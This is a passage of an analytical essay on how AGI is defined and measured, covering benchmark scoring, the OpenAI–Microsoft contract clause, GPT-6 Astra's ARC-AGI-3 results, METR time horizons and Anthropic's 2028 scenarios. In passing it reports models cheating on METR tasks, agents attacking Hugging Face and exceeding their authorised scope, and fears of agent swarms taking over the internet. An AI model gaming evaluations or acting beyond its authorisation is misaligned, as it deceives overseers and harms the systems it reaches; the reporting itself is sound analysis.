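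Fourati has a good reason for penalising imbalance, because human abilities depend on one another. Someone who can't hold a problem in mind will struggle to reason about it, however logical they are. But the new measure depends on an arbitrary choice. It uses a geometric mean, which should be zero if a model scores zero in any domain. To avoid this, Fourati replaces zeros with a millionth of full marks, which gives GPT-5 a score of 16%. Using a thousandth instead would have given about 31%. There is no basis for choosing between them, because neither number measures anything about the model.

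Fourati also applies the geometric mean within domains. This lowers GPT-5's auditory score from about 60% to nearly zero because the model failed the tests of rhythm, musical judgement and telling speech sounds apart. Many well-educated adults can't keep a beat either, but that doesn't mean they can hardly hear.

As support, Fourati notes that 24% is much closer than 58% to GPT-5's scores on the ARC-AGI-2 reasoning puzzles, which were about 10% or 18% depending on the version. This is weak evidence, since two percentages can be close without measuring the same thing. The scores also stopped matching later, unless GPT-5.5 had gained long-term memory. GPT-5.5 scored 79% on those puzzles in CAISI's tests, but a system without long-term memory can't score above about 38% on Fourati's measure.

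### Why 57% is not 57% of the distance

GPT-5's score of 57% would mean it is 57% of the way to AGI only if each point represented the same amount of progress. The improvement from GPT-4 to GPT-5 shows that the points are very unequal. The score rose by 30 points in the 29 months between the two releases, and at that pace it would reach 100% in early 2029. But GPT-5 gained nothing in long-term memory storage, retrieval or speed, which account for 23 of the 43 missing points, and if those three domains continued to show no progress, no model would ever reach 100%.

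Ten of the 30 points came from sight and hearing, where GPT-4 had scored zero because it could process neither images nor sound. Adding these abilities is a real improvement, but later models can't gain points by adding them again.

The score also depends on how the domains are weighted. Hendrycks and colleagues chose equal weights to reward breadth, and they accept that other weights would be reasonable. McGrew's earlier list treats storing and retrieving long-term memories as one ability. If the definition did the same and gave the resulting nine domains equal weight, GPT-5 would score 61% instead of 57%, and the system without memory would score 94%. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) proposes another score based on CHC theory but gives half the weight to sensing and movement. On that scale, a perfect mind without a body would score 50%.

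Some of the smaller weights are hard to defend if the aim is to judge how much a system could change the world. A natural-sounding voice is worth three points, while planning is worth one, the same as moving a mouse pointer quickly.

The scale also stops at human level. GPT-5 already has full marks in mathematics, so a successor that solved problems no mathematician could solve would score no higher there. An AI could become far more useful to a government, or far more dangerous, without its score changing. Conversely, a scholar who was born deaf would lose most of the points for hearing but would be no further from general intelligence than anyone else.

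Neither average is a good measure of distance from AGI, because the same improvement in one domain can look like a small step on one and about half the distance on the other. Fourati considers a future model that matches GPT-5 except that its long-term memory score is 30% rather than 0%. Using the published scores, the plain average would rise from 57% to 60%, while the geometric mean (without the artificial floor) would rise from zero to about 54%.

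The profile is more informative than either total because it shows specific things GPT-5 couldn't do, and evaluators can check whether later models can do them.

### Rival definitions and what each counts as arrival

Other definitions of AGI would set a different threshold. Google DeepMind's "Levels of AGI", a 2023 paper by Morris and colleagues, ranks systems by how they compare with skilled adults. At its "competent" level, a system does at least as well as the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks, so it could qualify despite some serious weaknesses. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, sets a much higher bar in a definition quoted by Toner, who proposed the adaptation buffer. He requires a system to show all the cognitive capabilities humans have.

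OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This standard is in some ways harder to meet than the checklist, because it requires autonomy as well as specialised working knowledge, which Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately leave out. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) praises definitions based on human testing for being precise about whom they compare machines with, but points out that the checklist excludes autonomous agency and doesn't say whether answering prompts is enough. A system might therefore get full marks without being able to run a project unsupervised.

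The charter is also ambiguous about whether AGI must do physical work. Read literally, it covers building houses and caring for patients, so AGI would need capable robots. Fortune (2025) describes OpenAI's public definition as covering economically valuable *cognitive* tasks, which would remove that requirement.

The computer scientist François Chollet defines general intelligence as the ability to learn new skills efficiently outside the training data, and gives less weight to what a system can already do. A model that knew every profession but couldn't learn a new one would not meet this definition.

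Toner would drop the term "AGI". She describes it as a "fuzzy cloud" of related ideas, which was useful for pointing at something far away but is confusing now that the best systems are inside the cloud.

| Approach | What counts as arrival | Would a system with nine perfect domains and no memory qualify? |
|---|---|---|
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Full marks in all ten domains | No |
| "Levels of AGI" | At least median skilled performance on most cognitive tasks | Possibly |
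| OpenAI's charter | Outperforming humans at most valuable work, with high autonomy | Only if it could do the work without remembering it |
| Chollet | Efficiently learning skills outside the training data | Probably not, if the skills have to last |
| Toner | No single point of arrival | The question is not useful |

The answers differ because the system's abilities are uneven. If AI had improved evenly across all abilities, it would have met most of these definitions at about the same time, and the choice of definition would hardly have mattered.

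### The OpenAI–Microsoft clause

For almost seven years, a contract between Microsoft and OpenAI depended on what AGI meant. Microsoft's 2019 investment gave it rights to OpenAI's technology only until OpenAI built AGI. The contract became public in 2026 as evidence in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed* (techyes, 2026) reports that its definition of AGI used almost the same words as OpenAI's charter.

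Those words may be adequate for a mission statement, but a judge couldn't tell from them which jobs to count or how to compare a machine with the people doing those jobs. Fortune reported that OpenAI also had the sole power to decide when it had reached AGI. This gave it an incentive to declare success early, and Microsoft reportedly worried that it would.

The companies later tried a financial test. In *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, Willison (2026) quotes a report by The Information that a 2023 agreement tied AGI to systems able to generate about $100 billion in profit, the most that OpenAI's earliest investors could receive. This test had little to do with AGI, although profit is easier to measure than intelligence. A popular but limited product might pass it, and a brilliant system given away for free might fail. Someone would also still have to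 judge whether a system was able to generate the profit. According to The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns*, OpenAI was losing money at the time and didn't expect an annual profit until 2029.

In October 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that an independent expert panel would have to verify any declaration of AGI (OpenAI, 2025). Verification would end revenue sharing between the companies. Microsoft's access to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end on verification or in 2030, whichever came first. But Microsoft would keep its rights to models and products until 2032 whether or not AGI arrived, so less would depend on the panel's decision than had depended on OpenAI's under the original contract.

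The next revision, on 27 April 2026, removed the trigger. OpenAI will keep paying Microsoft a share of its revenue until 2030, up to a fixed total, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress" (OpenAI, 2026). Microsoft's licence still runs until 2032 but is no longer exclusive. The announcement doesn't mention AGI. Willison infers that the AGI clause no longer exists, and The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* reports that it was removed. Exame's *OpenAI e Microsoft enterram contrato para AGI antes mesmo da sua criação* (2026) adds that there is no longer a panel, or any formal duty for OpenAI to announce that it has reached AGI.

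The lack of an agreed definition of AGI was only one reason the clause failed. OpenAI also wanted to sell its products through Amazon. Microsoft thought this might breach its contract with OpenAI, and the dispute reportedly prompted the final negotiation. Still, two companies with excellent lawyers and billions of dollars at stake tried a verbal definition, a profit target and a panel of experts before settling on dates and a cap on payments.

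A government that tied emergency powers or export rules to the arrival of AGI would face the same difficulty. Developers would have reason to deny reaching AGI if the law brought restrictions, and to claim it if the law brought money. The compute thresholds in European and Californian law at least avoid a dispute over whether AGI has arrived.

### Few missing abilities, or no single goal

In *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, Khoja and Hiscott (2025) argue that the remaining abilities are few and within reach. Khoja co-wrote the definition, so he isn't a neutral judge of its usefulness. The article sorts future advances by size. Ordinary engineering brings steady improvements, a "standard breakthrough" is comparable to the first reasoning models of 2024, and a "paradigm shift" to the invention of the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Khoja and Hiscott expect ordinary engineering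 to fill every gap except long-term memory storage, which they think needs a standard breakthrough.

There is a fairly good case that models' problems with vision are tractable. On part of SPACE, a test of spatial reasoning, GPT-4o scored 43.8% in 2024 and GPT-5 scored 70.8% in 2025, compared with 88.9% for the average person. Models also did 15 to 40 points better on a visual reasoning test when they received the puzzles as text, which suggests that they often failed at perceiving the puzzles rather than reasoning about them. Hallucination seems tractable too, since Anthropic's models made things up much less often than OpenAI's.

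The evidence is thinner for other abilities. On a test of whether events in a video are physically possible, the best models did only slightly better than chance. Khoja and Hiscott say that rapid improvement wouldn't surprise them, but they have no trend to support this. Both models scored zero on long-term memory. Khoja and Hiscott's optimism about it rests mainly on the attention the problem is receiving and on remarks by company leaders, including Amodei, that existing ideas might solve it. Those leaders know more than outsiders about unpublished research, but they also need to raise money. Breakthroughs are also hard to predict, so Khoja's estimate of a 50% chance that a public model will score above 95% by the end of 2028 is more a personal judgement than a calculation.

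Toner could accept all of this and still reject the term, because she objects to people using it for different things, not because she thinks machines will fail to acquire the missing abilities. One person may mean OpenAI's o3 model with access to tools, while another means an AI that could run a civilisation without humans. She notes that serious people claimed AGI had arrived in April 2025, December 2025 and February 2026, while others thought it was at least a decade away. Much of that disagreement is about what "AGI" means, though some is about what AI can do.

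Toner asks why a score of 100% should matter more than the day a system can do a particular job. Khoja and Hiscott have a partial answer, because everyone who uses their definition knows exactly what they are forecasting. This helps people compare forecasts, but it doesn't show that anything important happens at 100%.

The two sides would probably also disagree about workarounds. A developer can give a model with poor memory a very long context window, the amount of text it can consider at once, or let it search a database of past work. Hendrycks and colleagues call these "capability contortions" and argue that they create an illusion of generality, because they are expensive and break down when a task needs weeks of accumulated experience. That objection is sensible for someone studying the mind, but an employer or a military commander would care only whether the workaround was good enough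 for the task.

Others doubt that general intelligence is a single thing. Howard Gardner's theory of multiple intelligences, for example, treats abilities such as bodily movement as separate intelligences. Against this, Hendrycks and colleagues cite studies in which the capabilities of different AI systems correlate closely with the compute used to train them, so models that are better at one task tend to be better at others. But such evidence can't reveal an ability that every model lacks. If every model scores zero for long-term memory, those scores won't correlate with scores for other abilities, and the models may appear to differ only in general capability.

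A more cynical objection is that AGI is a marketing term. One reader replied to Toner's essay that such language has been "deployed as a weapon or strategy", and Exame observes that since the clause disappeared, the concept has had almost no importance except as a story. The suspicion is reasonable, because the old contract gave OpenAI a financial reason to declare AGI. But it also gave Microsoft a reason to deny it, and neither company's interest determines what the models could do. The charge of hype is more convincing against announcements that name no test than against a checklist on which OpenAI's newest model scored zero for memory.

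### Abilities that would change national power

The case for an American lead depends on AGI meaning something that would make a country stronger. Hendrycks and colleagues don't claim this for their definition, which they say measures human-level cognition, not economic value, and doesn't directly predict automation. They also list other kinds of AI that matter strategically and might arrive before or after AGI.

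One of these is "Cyberwarfare AI", which could plan and carry out complex attacks on power grids, financial systems or defence networks. Such a system wouldn't need to appreciate music or remember earlier conversations. Claude Mythos Preview, which had not been given an AGI score, took over a simulated company network in April 2026. That network was poorly defended, so the result falls well short of cyberwarfare, but it is better evidence of cyberattack ability than a total score that includes rhythm and reaction time. The same reasoning applies to an AI that could design a pandemic virus, although such a weapon might endanger the country that made it as much as its rivals.

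"Recursive AI" is closer to what Anthropic and others have in mind when they warn that a lead could grow. It could do all the research and development needed to build a better AI, without human help. Toner independently names fully automated AI research as one of the milestones people should discuss instead of AGI. A system could reach this point with a poor hearing score, but it's harder to see how it could manage long research projects without some form of memory, built in or improvised.

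The definition of AGI in OpenAI's charter is more relevant to economic strength than the checklist is, particularly if it includes physical work. Hendrycks and colleagues use the term "Replacement AI" for systems that do almost every task better and more cheaply than people. Such systems would transform a country's industry and its capacity to produce weapons. But Replacement AI is a far more demanding standard than matching one well-educated adult at desk work, and we can infer little about how close models are to it from evidence that they are close to the easier standard.

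Building AI systems with these abilities in a laboratory would not by itself make a country powerful. Its government would also need enough compute to run them at scale, and companies and armed forces able to use them, none of which an AGI score measures.

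## GPT-6 Astra and the claim that AGI has arrived

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. At the launch, its president, Greg Brockman, said that people might look back and decide that AGI was created "about this time", perhaps with this model, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. Three days later, Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote without qualification that "AGI has arrived".

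The main evidence for the claim was Astra's score of 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, published a second score of 62.7% for the model on the same day and declined to call it AGI.

### Who said what

In the spring, Brockman said he was "70 to 80% there", according to R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI*. By September he said "I do think we're there", though he called this a personal view. OpenAI's official launch posts listed benchmark results and didn't mention AGI, according to The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026).

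Huang was congratulating OpenAI, a customer in which Nvidia had invested $30 billion in February. In his post, he mentioned that OpenAI had trained Astra on more than 100,000 Nvidia chips, with 400,000 more to come. These ties don't make his claim false, but they are a reason not to treat it as an independent judgement.

Huang had said much the same in March. *"We've achieved AGI," says Nvidia CEO, but his own examples suggest otherwise* (Jacobs, 2026) describes an interview in which the podcaster Lex Fridman defined AGI as a system that could start and run a technology company worth more than $1 billion. Huang thought this was already possible, but pointed out that Fridman hadn't required the company to last. He put the chance of 100,000 AI agents building another Nvidia at zero. The best models could barely play the ARC-AGI-3 games then, so Astra's score can hardly have persuaded him.

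Gary Marcus, the AI critic who helped write the checklist definition of AGI, replied to the September post within hours. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* quotes him as saying Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions". AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) also found that neither Huang nor Brockman had specified a definition or a test.

In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) called the model itself a genuine advance. He was pleased that it built symbolic models of the games it played, an approach he had promoted for years. He thought the key question was how robust this ability was, and he expected problems with open-ended real-world tasks.

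Forrester, a consultancy, made a more careful case that AGI has arrived, using criteria it had published in August 2025. It considers Astra "competent AGI", meaning the model can work effectively in a specific domain under close supervision. Forrester deserves credit for publishing its criteria in advance, but a supervised system limited to one domain at a time lacks much of what people usually mean by "general".

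Forrester also accuses Marcus of moving the goalposts by bringing up ten tasks from a bet he made in 2024, some of which would require something closer to superintelligence. That is a fair complaint about the bet, but Marcus could make his case with the checklist alone. It requires full marks for long-term memory, and Forrester concedes that what Astra learns "dies with the run".

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, also believed that AI was advancing very quickly, but he didn't treat that as a reason to race. In an essay published on the day of Huang's post, he argued that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer.

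### How ARC-AGI-3 works

ARC-AGI-3 consists of small turn-based games without instructions. One is a maze with guards and moving patrols. A player has to find out what the controls do, work out the goal, and plan a way to reach it. The games need no specialist knowledge. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that they test exploration, modelling, goal-setting and planning.

The score depends on which levels an agent completes and how many actions it uses. The foundation tested about 500 members of the public and, for each level, took the median number of actions among those who finished it. An agent that makes many wrong moves before completing a level therefore gets less credit than one that learns quickly. Computation between moves doesn't count as an action, so the score measures how much experience an agent needs, regardless of how long it thinks.

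The foundation says humans can solve every game, but this doesn't mean a typical person would score 100%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the foundation's records that the average tester scored 48% on the public games. Astra's lower result, 62.7%, might therefore be better than an average person's, although it comes from a different, semi-private set of games.

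The best AI score on these games rose about 125-fold in less than six months. Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score at the March 2026 launch, 0.50% after the foundation rescored the results in April. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol later reached 7.8%, and Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% in July. Astra scored 62.7% in September with the same kind of minimal test set-up.

### Two scores for one model

The foundation ran Astra with two harnesses, which differ in what the model retains between moves. Astra writes private reasoning before it makes a move. The Standard harness carries forward only the visible notes that the model selects. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the private reasoning, and when the record gets too long, it uses compaction, which replaces older material with a summary.

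In July, OpenAI had tested how memory affected GPT-5.6 Sol's performance. The official harness discarded the model's reasoning after every action, so Sol had to work out the game again each time. It also cut off the oldest part of the record once the text passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and turned on compaction, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced a sixth as much text.

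ARC Prize reported Astra's results at six settings for reasoning effort, which controls how much the model thinks before it acts.

| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Approximate cost, Standard | Approximate cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
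| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

Memory made more difference than reasoning effort. With the Provider Adapter, Astra scored 96.7% even with reasoning switched off, 34 points above its best result with the Standard harness. The runs were also cheaper because Astra didn't have to work out the same things again.

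With the Standard harness, Astra did better with no reasoning than with a little. This may be because a model with no private reasoning has to put all its ideas in its notes, where it can find them again, while a model that reasons a little may leave its best ideas in its reasoning, which the harness discards. ARC Prize doesn't offer an explanation, and the difference could also be partly chance.

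### Which score is fair?

The Standard harness is fairer for comparing models because every developer's model gets the same simple interface. ARC Prize also believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games under these conditions. This is reasonable, because deciding what to write down is part of intelligence, and a person with a notebook could manage it.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists the model's 99.9% in the same table as 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 30.2% for Claude Opus 5. The older models used the Standard harness, and a footnote mentions that Astra used a different one. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the proper comparison with Sol is 62.7% against 7.8%, and admits that its own launch coverage made the same mistake. The proper comparison puts Astra's score at about eight times Sol's, rather than the 13 times implied by OpenAI's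 table.

The case for the Provider Adapter is that it comes closer to how people use the model. OpenAI trains its models to keep their earlier reasoning, and its products keep it too. Human players also remember their plans from one move to the next when they are tested. OpenAI also says that the two settings don't specifically target ARC-AGI-3, which is supported by the fact that Sol had already gained from them in July.

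Live Science reports the complaint that rival developers can't use the adapter, while The Next Web says the adapter relies on documented features that any developer can call. Both can be true, because anyone building a product on OpenAI's models can use these features, but Anthropic can't use them to run Claude.

But other companies can build harnesses too. The Next Web reports that Claude Opus 5 cleared every level using one built by Nvidia. This is a weaker result than 99.9% because it doesn't account for the number of actions taken, but it suggests that good software around an older model can achieve much of what made Astra look exceptional. If completing these games were enough for AGI, Opus 5 in Nvidia's harness could also be called AGI.

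The harness also matters when comparing models from different countries. It changed Astra's score by 37 points, more than the 33 points by which DeepSeek V4 Pro trailed GPT-5.5 on ARC-AGI-2. A fair comparison of a Chinese and an American model requires the same harness for both or, failing that, the best one available for each.

The 99.9% score is the better guide to what customers can get from Astra at games like these. In the runs behind that score, which used the Provider Adapter, Astra took fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize had expected AI to need far more exploration than people, and acknowledges that it was wrong about frontier models.

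Neither score can establish that Astra is AGI. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, and ARC Prize said when it launched ARC-AGI-3 that a perfect score wouldn't prove AGI. ARC Prize co-founder Mike Knoop wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet". *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, a February response by Marcus and two colleagues to an essay in *Nature*, argues more broadly that claims of AGI confuse high benchmark scores with flexibility in the real world.

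### Measuring AI by the length of its tasks

METR, whose data Mozilla used to estimate how far open models lag, times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and gives the same tasks to AI models. For each model, it fits a curve showing how the chance of success falls as tasks take people longer. The model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%.

If a task takes a person time t and the model's horizon is h, the curve has roughly the form

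p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where p is the chance of success and β controls how quickly it falls. A horizon of two hours doesn't mean that the model works for two hours. It may finish in minutes.

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) estimated a time horizon of 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 and 214 minutes for GPT-5. A correction in March then lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20%. In May, METR added an estimate of 16 hours or more for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. Several estimates from 2026 suggest that the horizon doubles about every four months.

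METR warns that readings above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. The best models now solve so many of the longest tasks that their 50% point lies beyond most of the data, and METR has to extend the curve to find it. Suppose that the ten longest tasks in a set each take 16 hours, and that β is 0.8. A model that solves six of them has a horizon of about 27 hours, since

h = 16 × (0.6/0.4)^(1/0.8) ≈ 27.

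If it solves eight, the horizon is about 90 hours. Two extra tasks more than triple the result.

Cheating makes the readings even less certain. In June, METR estimated GPT-5.6 Sol's horizon at 11 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it counted attempts in which the model cheated. Counting these attempts as failures must give the lowest figure and counting them as successes the highest, while leaving them out gives a figure in between. If the horizon doubles every four months, the difference between 11 and 270 hours equals about a year and a half of progress.

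For someone deciding whether to trust a model with a job, 11 hours is the most sensible of these figures, because work that only appears finished is a failure. It may understate Sol's skill, since the model might have been able to complete some of the tasks it cheated on without cheating. But leaving those attempts out probably overstates its skill, because a model is likely to cheat more often on tasks it finds difficult.

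A 50% success rate is also a low standard for most jobs. With β at 0.8, a model with a 16-hour horizon would succeed 80% of the time on tasks of just under three hours, and 99% of the time only on tasks of about three minutes. A model can therefore have a horizon of two working days and still need someone to check its work. The three-minute figure is only a rough illustration, because the real curve may have a different shape at the extremes.

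### Real work, memory and reliability

Astra's best results outside games came from mathematics. Mathematicians had known for more than a decade that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers are at most 246 apart, and Julia Stadlmann had recently reduced that gap to 240. OpenAI reports that Astra helped reduce it to 186. This is useful new work that a model couldn't have produced by memorising answers. It fits Marcus's expectation that Astra would do best in fields where people can verify the results.

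Astra's results on professional tasks were less impressive. In OpenAI's own tests, it scored 41.4% on AutomationBench, a benchmark of professional work, and 40.9% on a set of data science tasks. Both scores were the highest in their comparisons but leave much room for improvement. Astra also trailed Claude Fable 5.1 by almost eight points on Humanity's Last Exam.

Astra scored 61 points on Artificial Analysis's index in September. That matched Sol and was five points behind Fable 5.1, according to The Next Web. On one of Artificial Analysis's knowledge tests, Astra's hallucination rate was 51%, compared with 92% for Sol, but that is still far too high for unsupervised work. Astra did worse than Sol on some tests, including scientific programming and long-context reasoning.

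It is hard to tell how much more reliable Astra is than its predecessor, partly because OpenAI kept changing the numbers. After publication, it changed Astra's rate on an internal hallucination benchmark from 4.2% to 2% and back to 4.2%. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy found that OpenAI had given barely any details about this benchmark, not even the number of questions. Vincent Sunn Chen of the AI company Snorkel AI gave a more innocent explanation for such revisions, saying that scores often change in the last hours before a launch while developers settle the configuration.

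Reliability includes staying within instructions, where OpenAI reported its clearest improvement. In a test it built after its agents attacked Hugging Face, Sol went beyond its authorised target in 48% of cases without production safeguards, while Astra never did. But the company later abandoned the planned release of a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, over safety concerns. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) says the newer model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope.

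Astra falls furthest short of the stricter definitions of AGI in learning over time. ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Astra comes close to this within a single game, but people also keep the skills they acquire. OpenAI has added a feature to Codex, its coding product, that lets Astra keep notes and search earlier parts of a long session. That may be good enough for many programming projects, but it is closer to consulting well-organised records than to learning from experience.

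### Forecasts and their definitions

Forecasts of AGI also vary with what forecasters are asked to predict. In July 2026, forecasters on Metaculus, a forecasting website, expected "weakly general AI" in August 2028 and the "first general AI system" in October 2032. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), from the Forecasting Research Institute, reported a median expert date of 2050. Superforecasters, people with a strong record of accurate predictions, gave 2047.

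| Forecast | Median date | What the AI must do |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, "weakly general AI" | August 2028 | Pass a form of the Turing test, do well on language puzzles and school mathematics, and explore an Atari game |
| Metaculus, "first general AI system" | October 2032 | Pass a two-hour Turing test, score highly on knowledge and programming tests, and assemble a model car |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | 2050, if it arrives before 2100 | Outperform professionals at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation |

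The Metaculus question on weakly general AI, the easiest standard on this list, requires that the system's training data contain fewer than ten copies of the SAT, an American university entrance exam. A model trained on much of the internet could fail to qualify even if it were very good at mathematics. The date on which the question resolves therefore depends partly on when someone builds and tests a system that meets the rules.

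The 2032 question requires robotics, which Astra doesn't have and which the institute's definition mostly leaves out. But the institute sets a much higher standard for desk work. Its AGI would have to be better than a very good lawyer, accountant and engineer, whereas the 2025 checklist compares AI with one well-educated adult. Someone could believe, without contradiction, that AI will meet the checklist by 2028 and the institute's standard only decades later.

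The institute's date also comes with a condition that people may miss when they quote it. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and 2050 is the median date only if that happens. Putting the two figures together gives a rough chance by 2050 of

0.8 × 0.5 = 40%.

The experts' overall median would therefore be later than 2050. But the institute has said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

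The difference between 2028 and 2050 comes partly from the different definitions and partly from different people answering the questions. Separating the two effects would require asking the same forecasters about every definition. All of these figures predate Astra, so they can't show whether it changed anyone's mind.

Financial markets provide a forecast of another kind. Roytburg (2026), in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, describes a test from economists, who expect the arrival of AGI to show up in real interest rates, which are rates after inflation. People who expect to be much richer soon have less reason to save, so borrowers must offer them more. In a standard economic model,

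r = ρ + θg,

where r is the real interest rate, ρ is people's impatience, g is the expected growth of consumption per person, and θ measures how strongly people prefer to spread their consumption evenly over time. If θ is 1 and expected growth rises from 2% to 10% a year, the real interest rate rises by eight percentage points.

Roytburg reports that investors didn't care about Huang's announcement, but they can be wrong, and they know less than OpenAI about its unreleased models. Investors might also accept that Astra is as capable as OpenAI says but expect companies to take many years to turn that capability into growth.

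## Anthropic's 2028 scenarios and the value of a lead

American models lead Chinese ones by about six to eight months, and the value of that lead depends on what the leader can do before its rival catches up. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the boldest claim in his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, arguing that a lead of a year or two in superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, would give its holder a decisive military advantage. Anthropic made a more measured case in *2028*, its policy paper of May 2026. In September, Amodei emphasised that a lead also allows a country to slow down without falling behind.

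### From compute to power

Anthropic's argument starts with chips, because the company says that most past gains in AI capability came from using more compute and that finding better algorithms also takes a lot of it. Aschenbrenner credited algorithms with at least half of the progress. If Anthropic is right, a lead is easier to keep, because algorithms are easier to steal than chips are to obtain. Aschenbrenner thought someone could pass on the key ideas behind a model in an hour's phone call, whereas a rival without enough chips has to buy, smuggle or make them.

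Anthropic argues that capable models lead to economic and military strength, and its best evidence comes from software. With access to Claude Mythos Preview, the developers of the Firefox browser fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. Anthropic also expects AI to speed up research in semiconductors, biotechnology and materials, and says that China's army already uses DeepSeek models to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles. The Firefox result may not carry over to weapons such as missiles, because they have to be manufactured, whereas a browser needs only new code.

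Aschenbrenner illustrated the military value of technology with the Gulf War, in which a US-led coalition with a technological lead of 20 to 30 years destroyed the Iraqi army in 100 hours of ground fighting. The coalition lost 292 people, while Iraq lost between 20,000 and 50,000. He expected superintelligence to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. At ten times the usual pace, a lead of two or three years would equal 20 or 30 years of ordinary progress, about the size of the coalition's lead, and a lead of eight months would equal less than seven years.

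Aschenbrenner expected a lead of a couple of years to be decisive even against a country with nuclear weapons, partly because automated factories could turn new designs into millions of drones and missile interceptors. If AI improved fast enough, a lead of only months might be decisive. The leader might not need the factories in that case, because it could shut down an enemy's forces by hacking, or threaten the enemy with smaller drone swarms and new biological weapons. He presents this quicker route only as a possibility, and it is the most speculative part of his case.

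A lead can also give its holder time for safety work. Aschenbrenner imagined the leader delaying for six months at a critical point to check that it could control its AI systems. It could delay that long with a two-year lead, but with a two-month lead it would have "no margin at all for safety".

Amodei says developers would use the time to study current models, which are capable enough for researchers to learn from their failures. He thinks a slowdown made little sense in 2023, because models were too weak to deceive people or attack computers in any serious way. Studying them to learn about such dangers would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He considers the matter urgent because he fears that within six to 12 months a swarm of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face might be able to take over the entire internet.

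### The two scenarios

Anthropic describes two scenarios for 2028. In one, the US government tightens chip controls and stops Chinese companies from distilling American models. In the other, it does neither.

| | Washington acts | Washington does not act |
|---|---|---|
| American lead in models | 12 to 24 months, and growing | A few months |
| Adoption | Rapid in the United States and allied countries | China puts slightly weaker models to better use |
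| World market | American, outside a few autocracies | Cheap Chinese models and data centres spread, especially in poorer countries |
| Cybersecurity | Defenders fix weaknesses and shut out Chinese hackers | Chinese hackers get into more critical infrastructure |

In the first scenario, China would not match the American models of 2028 until 2029 or 2030. Today's gap of six to eight months falls between the two scenarios, and Anthropic doesn't describe what would happen if that gap continued.

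In the second scenario, American models are still ahead, but China gains the advantage by using AI more widely and selling it more cheaply. Anthropic accepts that "intelligence alone is not sufficient", though it considers model capability the most important front of the competition, ahead of adoption, foreign sales and political stability. A reader could fairly conclude from this scenario that a lead in adoption matters more than a lead in model capability.

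### Why closeness to AGI carries the argument

If the capability of the best models doubles every D months, a country that leads by L months has models 2^(L/D) times as capable as its rival's.

| Lead | Ability doubles every 4 months | Ability doubles every month |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 2 times | 16 times |
| 8 months | 4 times | 256 times |
| 12 months | 8 times | 4,096 times |
| 24 months | 64 times | about 17 million times |

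The length of task that AI models can complete, as measured by METR, has recently doubled roughly every four months. At that pace, a developer with an eight-month lead has models that can complete tasks four times as long as its rivals' models can, and the ratio would be the same in 2035. The lead becomes far more valuable only if progress speeds up, and the main reason to expect this is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems take over the work of building their successors. The argument therefore depends on AI being close to automating AI research, which it could do without meeting every definition of AGI.

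These figures measure ability rather than power. On METR's measure, a factor of four means tasks that take a person four times as long, which doesn't imply four times the economic output or military strength. A hacker who can already break into a network gains little from becoming 256 times better at it. To turn ability into power, a country also needs chips to run its models, organisations that can use them and, for many purposes, factories. The largest numbers in the table mostly show that monthly doubling couldn't continue for long.

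Even an advantage of a factor of 256 would last only eight months if the rival followed the same path eight months later, because the rival would reach every level in turn, including the one at which AI speeds up research. To gain lasting power, the leader would have to use those months to stop the rival, or have so much more compute that the gap kept growing. Aschenbrenner relies on the first possibility and Anthropic on the second.

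### Is AI already speeding up AI research?

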